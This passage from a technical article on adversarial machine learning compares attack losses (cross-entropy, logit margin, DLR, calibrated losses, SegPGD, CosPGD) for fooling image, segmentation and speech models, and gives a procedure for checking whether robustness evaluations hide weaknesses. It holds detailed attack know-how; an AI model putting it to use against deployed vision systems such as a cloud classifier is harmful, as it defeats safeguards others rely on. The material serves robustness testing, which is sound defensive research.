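| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 11.7% |
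| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3% | 13.8% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 13.9% |
| Margin calibration | 76.5% | 14.5% |
| Angle calibration | 77.2% | 0.5% |

On ResNet-50, success falls again above T = 5, to 72.3% at T = 100. Rounding and vanishing gradients cannot explain this decline, since both diminish as T grows. Some pressure on the most likely rival classes evidently helps on this network, while the attack does better on VGG-16 when it spreads that pressure widely or drops it.

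Combining T = 5 with the angle loss gave the best result from ResNet-50, 82.4%, but only 2.3% from VGG-16. Weng and colleagues recommend margin calibration as the safest single choice because it worked on all four source networks and needs no tuning.

That advice does not hold for unlikely targets. The next table shows success rates for targets ranging from the second most likely class to the least likely in the model's original prediction. The two studies report closely matching figures for the logit loss but not for cross-entropy.

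| Study and loss | 2nd | 200th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, cross-entropy | 89.9% | 49.7% | 25.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, logit loss | 83.8% | 75.0% | 52.8% |
| Weng and colleagues, cross-entropy | 77.4% | 26.9% | 7.0% |
| Weng and colleagues, logit loss | 83.7% | 74.5% | 52.4% |
| Weng and colleagues, T = 10 | 89.0% | 81.0% | 62.5% |
| Weng and colleagues, margin | 87.4% | 61.3% | 23.0% |
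| Weng and colleagues, angle | 92.4% | 80.3% | 66.3% |

In Zhao and colleagues' test, cross-entropy beat the logit loss when the target was the runner-up, so a test with only easy targets would have reversed the ranking. Margin calibration may struggle with low-ranked targets because two other classes can be nearly tied for first place before the target takes the lead. Dividing by the small gap between them then makes the rescaled logits very large, and almost all the downward push falls on one of those two classes.

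Calibration did not improve on the logit loss against Google Cloud Vision. The logit loss reached the target on 16 of 100 images, compared with 15 for T = 5 and 12 for margin calibration. When the attacks instead varied the input by projecting the image onto three-dimensional objects, T = 5 beat the logit loss on average from all four source networks, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. None of these attacks succeeded more than 1.7% of the time against the two adversarially trained models in that test.

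The temperature also helped in training an image generator for targeted attacks. Average success on the four test models other than the source was 76.0% for a generator trained with ordinary cross-entropy, 79.7% with TTP's own losses, and 90.2% with T = 5. The size of the gradient matters more here because training combines gradients from many images, and images with p_t near 1 contribute very little.

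*Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) criticises the earlier calibrations because an attacker has to choose the best one for each new source model. It proposes a Gaussian-based version and reports higher success rates than with the logit loss. The logit loss beat ordinary cross-entropy in the 2020 ranking, but several rescaled losses later beat the logit loss on most source networks.

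A gradient that never shrinks can also be a disadvantage when the attack has a second aim. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a term that rewards similarity between the internal features of the whole image and those of a part of it. The term improved transfer only slightly when the main loss was the logit loss. The paper attributes this to the logit loss being unbounded while the similarity term is bounded. A more direct reason is that the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks once the target class leads, so the similarity term then dominates the update, whereas the gradient of the logit loss stays equally strong.

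### One perturbation, many decisions

A semantic segmentation model assigns every pixel a class, such as road, car or pedestrian. The attacker wants a single perturbation to cause as many wrong labels as possible, so the attack usually sums the losses of all the pixels. Pixels that are already misclassified can then determine the direction of the attack.

Suppose the model assigns one of two classes to each of three output pixels, A, B and C. One colour value in the input affects all three, and the attacker can raise or lower it by up to 1 unit. A positive margin again means a wrong label.

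| Output pixel | Margin at the start | Change for each unit of brightening |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +5 |
| B | -1 | -2 |
| C | -1.5 | -2 |

Darkening the input by 1 unit gives margins of 1, 1 and 0.5, so all three labels are wrong. Brightening it by 1 gives 11, -3 and -3.5, so only A is wrong, as it was before the attack.

The sum of the three margins rises at a rate of 5 - 2 - 2 = 1 as the input brightens, so an attack on the unclamped margins brightens the input. Clamping each margin at κ = 0 removes A's 5 from the gradient, so the rate becomes -4 and the attack darkens the input until all three labels are wrong.

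The attack has to clamp each pixel's loss before adding the losses up. The three margins sum to 3.5 at the start, so clamping the total at 0 would stop the attack immediately, while two pixels are still classified correctly.

Cross-entropy makes the problem worse. For an untargeted attack, it weights each pixel's margin by 1 - p_y, which is 0.998 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.18 for C. The combined rate in the wrong direction is 4.1, more than four times the rate with unclamped margins.

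### SegPGD and CosPGD

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, found the same imbalance during attacks on real segmentation models, where the loss of the wrongly labelled pixels made up most of the total. Their attack separates the two groups and changes their weights over the run:

```
loss = (1 - λ) · (cross-entropy summed over correct pixels)
         +  λ  · (cross-entropy summed over wrong pixels)

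λ = (t - 1) / (2T)      at step t of T
```

The attack starts by weighting only the correctly classified pixels and ends by weighting correctly and incorrectly classified pixels nearly equally. Two other schedules with the same start and end weights worked about equally well.

Gu and colleagues bring misclassified pixels back into the loss later in the attack because ignoring them throughout (λ = 0) worked badly. Pixels that the attack had already caused the model to misclassify returned to their correct labels after a few more steps. Fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 0.3 also did worse than changing λ on a schedule.

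This result suggests a problem with clamping at κ = 0, which also ignores every pixel that is already wrong. With a positive κ, the loss for each pixel goes flat only once the pixel is wrong by a margin of κ. With κ = 0 and steps of 0.2, the three-pixel attack stops when C's margin is only 0.1. With κ = 0.5, it takes one more step and C's margin reaches 0.5.

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replace the split between correct and wrong pixels with a smooth weight. For each pixel, they multiply the cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the model's probabilities and the correct label:

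```
weight = p_y / (Euclidean length of the probability vector)
```

The CosPGD weight is close to 1 for a confidently correct pixel and close to 0 for a confidently wrong one. The next table shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the margin of a two-class pixel, treating that weight as a constant.

| p_y | Cross-entropy | SegPGD, first step | CosPGD | Margin clamped at κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
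| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

CosPGD concentrates on pixels close to either side of the decision boundary. Both attacks stop misclassified pixels from dominating, but neither restores the gradient of confidently correct pixels, where cross-entropy saturates. The clamped logit margin weights all correctly classified pixels equally.

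If the code also lets the gradient pass through the weight, CosPGD behaves more like a clamp. For two classes, the weighted loss is highest when p_y is about 0.41, so the attack would stop lowering p_y soon after changing a pixel's predicted label, and would raise it again if it fell below 0.41.

The three-pixel example also shows a risk in SegPGD's schedule. These are the results of ten steps of 0.2, with the CosPGD weight held constant in the gradient:

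| Loss | First move | Wrong pixels after 4 steps | Wrong pixels after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Brighten | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of unclamped margins | Brighten | 1 | 1 |
| SegPGD | Darken | 3 | 1 |
| CosPGD | Darken | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of margins clamped at κ = 0 | Darken | 3 | 3 |

SegPGD changes all three labels by the fourth step. When no correct pixels remain, its loss is proportional to ordinary cross-entropy, so A's gradient dominates and the attack reverses. The example exaggerates this effect by making A very sensitive to the input. An evaluator can easily avoid the problem by saving the image with the most wrong pixels instead of the last one.

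Researchers usually score these attacks by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they count the pixels that both the prediction and the correct labelling assign to that class, and divide by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. They then average the results over the classes. A lower mIoU means a stronger attack. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked DeepLabV3, a common segmentation network, without a defence on PASCAL VOC 2012. With a budget of about 8/255 and 100 steps, PGD reduced mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost 0%.

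In the CosPGD paper's example images, PGD and SegPGD made the model label most of the image as a single class that was already present in it, so the region that really belonged to that class was still labeled correctly. CosPGD changed the labels in that region too.

CosPGD also needed fewer steps to rank two models correctly. PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 after three steps of SegPGD, but less robust after five or more. With CosPGD, DeepLabV3 looked more robust from the third step on. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that the gradient changed direction less often with CosPGD than with PGD or SegPGD, which they attribute to CosPGD's smooth weight.

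The number of steps matters a great deal in segmentation. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, Gu and colleagues attacked a PSPNet trained on adversarial examples from three-step PGD. Its mIoU was 28.79% after 10 steps of PGD, 9.29% after 40 and 3.95% after 100. Training the same network on three-step SegPGD examples instead raised the mIoU after 100 steps to 13.04%. With seven steps in training, the two methods were almost equal, at 22.8% for PGD and 23.13% for SegPGD.

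These studies support reducing the weight of misclassified pixels, but they do not isolate the effect of a clamped logit margin. Gu and colleagues tested Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was much weaker than PGD on most of the adversarially trained models. For example, it left one PSPNet with an mIoU of 52.23%, compared with 13.89% under 100 steps of PGD. Because this compares whole attacks, the gap may not come from the loss.

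Attacks cannot simply divide pixels into right and wrong in tasks with continuous outputs, such as optical flow, which estimates how far each pixel moves between two video frames. CosPGD still applies because it can compare the output with any target. In targeted attacks, it weights each pixel's loss by 1 minus the pixel's similarity to the target, so pixels already close to the target count less. On the KITTI 2015 driving scenes, a 40-step CosPGD attack brought more of the estimated motion close to the target than PGD did, and the largest remaining errors were smaller.

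### Speech frames and shared perturbations

A speech recogniser that scores a set of symbols for each short frame of a recording presents a similar problem. An attacker who wants a particular transcript needs the right symbol in every frame, or at least in enough of them, so extra confidence in one frame cannot make up for an error in another.

The saturation of cross-entropy is useful for targeted attacks of this kind. Suppose that the attack has already succeeded in 99 of 100 frames, where the target leads its only rival by 5, but the target still trails by 1 in the remaining frame. The table gives the remaining frame's share of the total weight in the gradient.

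| Loss summed over the frames | Weight of each won frame | Weight of the last frame | Last frame's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclamped targeted margin | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Targeted cross-entropy | 0.0067 | 0.73 | 52% |
| Targeted margin clamped at κ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The factor 1 - p_t acts as a gradual clamp here. A sign step removes a factor common to the whole loss but not differences in weight between the frames, because the attack adds the frames' gradients before it takes the sign. The plain logit loss would give the last frame only 1% of the weight, as the unclamped margin would.

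The same reasoning applies to a universal perturbation, which is a single perturbation that an attacker optimises over many images. Its success rate is the share of images whose predicted class it changes. Without a clamp, a few images with large gradients could raise the total loss while the others stay correctly classified. Clamping each image's margin separately prevents this.

Zhao and colleagues make targeted universal perturbations in a different way, which needs no set of images. They run the logit attack for 300 steps on a single uniform grey image and then add the resulting perturbation to 1,000 photographs. The attack makes only one decision, and the perturbation then has to transfer to images it has never seen, so continuing to push is an advantage again. The figures are success rates averaged over all 1,000 target classes, with a budget of 16 levels:

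| Model | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7% | 21.8% |
| VGG-16 | 20.1% | 65.9% |

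## Telling a saturated loss from a robust model

No single test shows whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the loss is faulty, but a series of tests, starting with the quickest, can find most of the known faults. A drop in robust accuracy during a test proves that the earlier figure was too high, while no change only makes the fault being tested for less likely. Where no source is named below, the interpretation of a result follows from the loss formulas.

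### Start with an attack that should always succeed

An L∞ budget of 255/255 lets an attack turn an image into any other, so an attack that still fails on some images is faulty, unless the model always predicts the same class. Carlini and colleagues recommend running this check and confirming that attacks succeed more often as the budget grows.

Mahmood and colleagues' ballot classifiers show why the second check is useful. With cross-entropy, APGD left a VGG-16 network with 2.0% accuracy at a budget of 32/255, 0% at 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does. With the logit margin, accuracy was 0% at both 64/255 and 255/255.

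In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues ran APGD without a perturbation budget on ten images for each of six published defences. With both cross-entropy and DLR, the attack failed on at least two of the ten images for every defence, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The attack failed on three or four images for Carmon and colleagues' model, one of the six, but when Croce and Hein ran all of AutoAttack on that model at 8/255, robust accuracy was only 0.01 points lower than with targeted DLR alone. A failure without a budget is a reason to continue testing, but it doesn't measure how far off the reported robust accuracy is at a small budget.

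### Record the gradient and the margin at every step

The next step is to rerun the failed attack on about 100 images and save three things at each step: the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero, the logit margin and the predicted class. The logit margin is useful even if the attack uses another loss, because its sign shows whether the model misclassifies the image.

| Gradient entries | Logit margin during the run | Likely cause |
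|---|---|---|
| All zero from the first step | Constant, below zero | Underflow, a clamp on the wrong side or a component without a derivative |
| Mostly nonzero | Falls or never rises | A sign error, rounding in the true-class component or a misleading gradient |
| Mostly nonzero | Jumps up and down | Steps that are too large, or a random or discontinuous model |
| Mostly nonzero | Still rising at the end | Too few steps |
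| Mostly nonzero | Levels off below zero | A robust model, a local maximum or the wrong target class |
| All zero late in the run | Above zero | A clamp or DLR's plateau, after the attack has succeeded |

Cross-entropy can be unreliable even when the share of zeros is low. At scale 10, the gradient in the running example is nonzero even though the true-class component has rounded to zero. If the true-class logit leads by more than about 17 in single precision, the evaluator should distrust cross-entropy regardless of the share of zeros.

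Changing the step size gives similar information without any logging, because the step size makes no difference when the gradient is zero everywhere. Croce and Hein ran six versions of PGD and one of APGD with cross-entropy on the Atzmon model, whose top logit exceeds the next by thousands. The model's accuracy was the same 78.94% under all seven attacks.

### Rescale the logits, then use 64-bit arithmetic

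If the attack used cross-entropy, the evaluator can divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 before the softmax, repeat the attack each time and test the resulting images on the unmodified model. A large drop in robust accuracy shows that the original attack missed adversarial examples because of the logit scale. An attack on the unclamped logit margin is a good control, because rescaling should not change its results if it uses sign steps. If the results clearly change with the divisor, the code may contain a clamp or use probabilities where it should use logits.

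Rescaling the logits changes both the rounding and the weights on the wrong classes. To test rounding alone, the evaluator should undo the rescaling and repeat the attack with the model, image and loss all in double precision (64 bits).

| Dividing the logits | 64-bit arithmetic | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the attack | Strengthens the attack | Rounding or underflow in the softmax |
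| Strengthens the attack | No change | Leads too large even for 64 bits, or better weights on the wrong classes |
| No change | Strengthens the attack | Rounding inside the network, or divisors that spread the gradient too widely |
| No change | No change | Precision is probably not the problem |

The size of the lead distinguishes the two explanations in the second row. When the lead is above about 744, the probabilities underflow even in double precision, so 64-bit arithmetic would not fix cross-entropy on the Atzmon model. Between about 37 and 744, 64-bit arithmetic helps only partly, because the true-class component of the gradient still rounds to zero. Mahmood and colleagues did not test 64-bit arithmetic, but the formula implies that the gradient for their ballot image, which has a lead of 97.8, would no longer be zero but would contain only the wrong class's component. With two classes,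 that may still be enough for the attack to succeed.

They also point out that PyTorch's convolutions on NVIDIA hardware use a format called TensorFloat-32 by default. It stores 10 bits of the fraction instead of the usual 23, so code that appears to run in single precision may compute less accurate logits. Turning this format off before switching to 64 bits shows whether the format was the cause.

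### Change the loss, split the margin and try several targets

The evaluator should then replace cross-entropy with the logit margin, and then with DLR, keeping the optimiser, steps and random starts the same. If robust accuracy falls, the attack using cross-entropy was missing adversarial examples. If it doesn't fall, the model may still be weak, because all these losses depend on the gradients of the same logits, so a fault inside the network can make the attack fail with any of them.

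A loss on the logits can also be weaker than cross-entropy. Pintor and colleagues attacked two defences that can reject suspicious inputs, using 100 images for each. APGD reduced accuracy on the first to 3% with cross-entropy, but only to 68% with DLR. On the second, called deep neural rejection, accuracy fell to 2% with cross-entropy and 20% with DLR. They found that the second model's scores tended to be nearly equal, and they say that DLR saturates because its denominator becomes extremely small. But by the DLR formula, a small denominator makes the gradient larger, so the problem is more likely to be the gradient's direction. An attack on a model that can reject inputs also needs a loss that steers it away from rejection, since a rejected image does not count as a success.

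The next test runs the attack on each half of the margin separately, once to raise the runner-up's logit and once to lower the true class's. If either half finds more adversarial examples than the full margin in the same number of steps, imbalanced gradients are misleading the attack. Ma and colleagues warn that the usual tests for masked gradients do not detect this fault. Counting zero gradients or switching to 64-bit arithmetic would not reveal it, because the gradients exist and can be accurate. Even if neither half does better, the full margin may still be pushing the input towards the wrong target class.

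To check whether an untargeted attack is aiming at a poorly chosen class, the evaluator can target each wrong class in turn and compare the result with untargeted runs that use the same total number of steps. If the targeted runs do clearly better, the untargeted attack's choice of class was poor. With 1,000 classes, however, 990 wrong classes are still untried after attacks on nine have failed.

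### Run an attack that needs no gradient

Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it improves the loss, so it needs the model's scores but no gradients. Carlini and colleagues expect a gradient-free attack to do worse than a gradient-based one, on average and on almost every image. They regard the opposite result as strong evidence of gradient masking.

A gradient-free attack still needs a suitable loss. At scale 10, the exact cross-entropy of the running example is about 0.000000002, but single-precision code normally returns 0. Small changes to the image leave this value at 0, so a random search can't use it to tell which changes help. The logit margin avoids this problem because it still varies with the image.

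Failing to find a problem with Square Attack is only weak evidence that a model is robust. In Croce and Hein's tests, the sensible-training model had 56.64% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 61.30% under Square Attack. One would expect a sound evaluation to show lower accuracy under the gradient attack, as this one did, yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 34.22%. The first bilateral-training model showed the same pattern, with 59.09% under APGD with cross-entropy, 64.22% under Square Attack and 29.35% under AutoAttack.

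A defence may be sound even when Square Attack is the strongest attack against it. One such MNIST model has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its accuracy was 94.88% under targeted DLR and 93.97% under Square Attack, so targeted DLR overestimated robust accuracy by at most 1.56 percentage points.

Some defences also block gradient-free attacks. The gradient-free Square Attack left Wang and colleagues' randomised ensemble with 78.61% accuracy, compared with 48.81% for APGD with cross-entropy. If a model rounds or thresholds its scores, the evaluator can use a hard-label attack, which needs only the predicted class. The Boundary Attack, for example, moves along the decision boundary and accepts only steps that keep the image misclassified, but it needs many more queries.

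### Three defences from AutoAttack's results

Three CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested illustrate these results. The model by Pang and colleagues is the version without adversarial training, and Zhang and Xu's defence is adversarial interpolation. The budget is 8/255 for the first two models and 0.031 for the third.

| Attack | Pang and colleagues | Zhang and Xu | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
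| None | 93.52% | 90.25% | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy, one run | 89.48% | 71.40% | 39.99% |
| APGD, cross-entropy, five runs | 85.58% | 69.36% | 32.38% |
| APGD, logit margin, five runs | Under 1% | 64% | 32% |
| APGD, untargeted DLR, five runs | 0.49% | 49.40% | 31.27% |
| APGD, targeted DLR, nine targets | 0.00% | 37.54% | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 0.00% | 38.99% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 66.88% | 20.44% |
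| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 36.45% | 18.50% |
| Figure in the defence's own paper | 31.4% | 68.7% | 52.4% |

Cross-entropy hid almost all of the weakness in Pang and colleagues' model. Replacing it with the logit margin was enough to break nearly every image, without several targets or a new optimiser. With cross-entropy, all seven versions of PGD and APGD left accuracy between 85.58% and 86.23%. Accuracy barely changed with the step size, which suggests that the gradient gave almost no direction, although confirming this would require a count of zeros. Square Attack shows that cross-entropy failed, but it still leaves 35.82% accuracy, which overestimates the robustness of a model that has none at this budget.

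Cross-entropy failed only partially on Zhang and Xu's model. PGD's result ranged from 62.52% to 71.77% depending on the step size, so the loss was not flat. An evaluator who tried only the logit margin as an alternative would have seen a drop of about five points and might have stopped there. Untargeted DLR removed another 15 points and targeted DLR another 12. Square Attack was only 4.5 points stronger than one run with cross-entropy, so it gave little indication of how much the evaluation had overestimated robustness.

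On Xiao and colleagues' model, every loss left accuracy between 31% and 33% when APGD had several runs. That agreement could easily make the estimate look reliable. But Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44% with one run of 5,000 queries, and a longer version with 10,000 queries and ten restarts left only 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. APGD did worse because the model's gradients were misleading. The defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of a layer and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch parts of the network on or off.

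A gradient-based attack can still break this type of defence if it smooths the gradients first. Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, increased the number of steps and kept the best image from each run. On 100 images, accuracy fell from 67% in the original evaluation to 9%. APGD without smoothing left accuracy at 35% with cross-entropy and 28% with DLR.

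### Logit pairing and the tuning of the attack

An attack can also fail because of settings unrelated to precision. Logit pairing trains a network to produce similar logits for pairs of images, such as an image and its adversarial version. Networks trained this way appeared to resist PGD, but Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) that better-tuned attacks overcame this apparent robustness. Croce and Hein cite this work as evidence that PGD can greatly overestimate robustness and that its success depends heavily on the step size.

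Training that pulls logits together does not by itself create the large leads that cause underflow, so a model trained this way could pass the tests for zero gradients and rounding while a badly tuned attack overestimates its robustness. Before accepting that the margin has levelled off, the evaluator should try several step sizes and more random starts. Croce and Hein's step sizes of a tenth, a quarter and twice the budget cover a wide range. Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack does not succeed more often.

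### Published checklists

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues covers the whole evaluation, from the assumptions about the attacker to the release of code. They call its items neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could satisfy all of them, while some of the strongest defences, including the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, do not. Several items add to the procedure above:

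- Check that an iterative attack beats a single-step attack.
- Try at least 10,000 random perturbations per image and check that they succeed less often than the gradient attack.
- Run the transfer test with high-confidence adversarial examples described earlier.
- Attack the same network with the defence removed.

Pintor and colleagues turn part of this advice into six automatic checks, which they call indicators of attack failure.

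| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero everywhere or the code cannot compute it | Replace the faulty component's derivative |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random perturbations |
| Silent success | The last image fails but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image |
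| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps contribute at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute but not the defended model | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The first two checks run on ten images before the main attack, since a fault detected by either would make a full run pointless. The next three follow the attack. The last check, also on ten images, runs only if the attack is still failing and no other check has triggered.

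Silent success is a coding error that makes an attack discard an adversarial example it has found, and an evaluator can easily miss it. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD implementations of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. When they repeated the original evaluation of a defence that randomly transforms its input, the error affected 33% of the images.

The check for incomplete optimisation uses the best loss so far. Suppose the best margin rises from -6 to -1.2 in 90 steps, then to -1 by step 100. The last ten steps contributed 0.2 of the total gain of 5, or 4%, so the attack needs more steps. But a completely flat loss does not improve in the last ten steps, so this check cannot detect saturation. On a network trained with defensive distillation, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 99% without triggering the check. The checks for unavailable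 gradients and unconstrained attack failure did trigger. Computing the loss from the logits reduced accuracy to 1%, compared with 95% in the original evaluation.

None of the six indicators directly tests for imbalanced gradients or a poor choice of target. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even if no indicator triggers. They also describe a RobustBench flag that marks an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack beats the gradient attacks, and note that this flag cannot catch every failure.

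According to Pintor and colleagues, later work found that 13 defences published after the 2019 guidelines were still less robust than claimed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends a less mechanical approach than following a checklist. The evaluator first studies how a defence works, then forms hypotheses about why it might still be vulnerable and builds an attack to test them. By this standard, an evaluator may change the loss to target a specific weakness, but running every available loss does not replace analysing the defence.

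*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test of the attack itself. The test builds a new two-class classifier from the defended model's features and plants adversarial examples in it. The evaluator then runs the same attack on this classifier. If the attack misses the planted examples, its failure on the original model is poor evidence of robustness. Finding them is encouraging but not conclusive, since any adversarial examples for the original model may be harder to find.

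An evaluator can test specifically for saturation by taking an undefended network that the attack breaks easily and multiplying its logits by 100. The attack should then succeed about as often as before. If it doesn't, its results on a confident model can't be trusted.

### What to report about the loss

The name of a loss is not enough for another evaluator to repeat an attack. "CW loss" can mean a targeted or an untargeted margin, with or without a clamp, and some code applies it to probabilities. A report should state:

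| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Formula | Logits or probabilities, the sign, any denominator or temperature, and whether the attack maximises or minimises |
| Clamp | The value of κ and the side on which the loss goes flat, or a statement that there is no clamp |
| Precision | The number format for the model and the loss, whether TensorFloat-32 was on, and any constant added to a denominator |
| Targets | Untargeted or targeted, the number of targets and their ranking, and whether any misclassification counts as a success |
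| Budget | The norm and ε, the step size, and the numbers of steps, random starts and runs per target |

If an evaluation uses several losses, Carlini and colleagues recommend combining the results image by image. Suppose one loss breaks half of the images and another breaks the other half. Each loss alone gives 50% robust accuracy, but the evaluation should report the combined figure of 0%.
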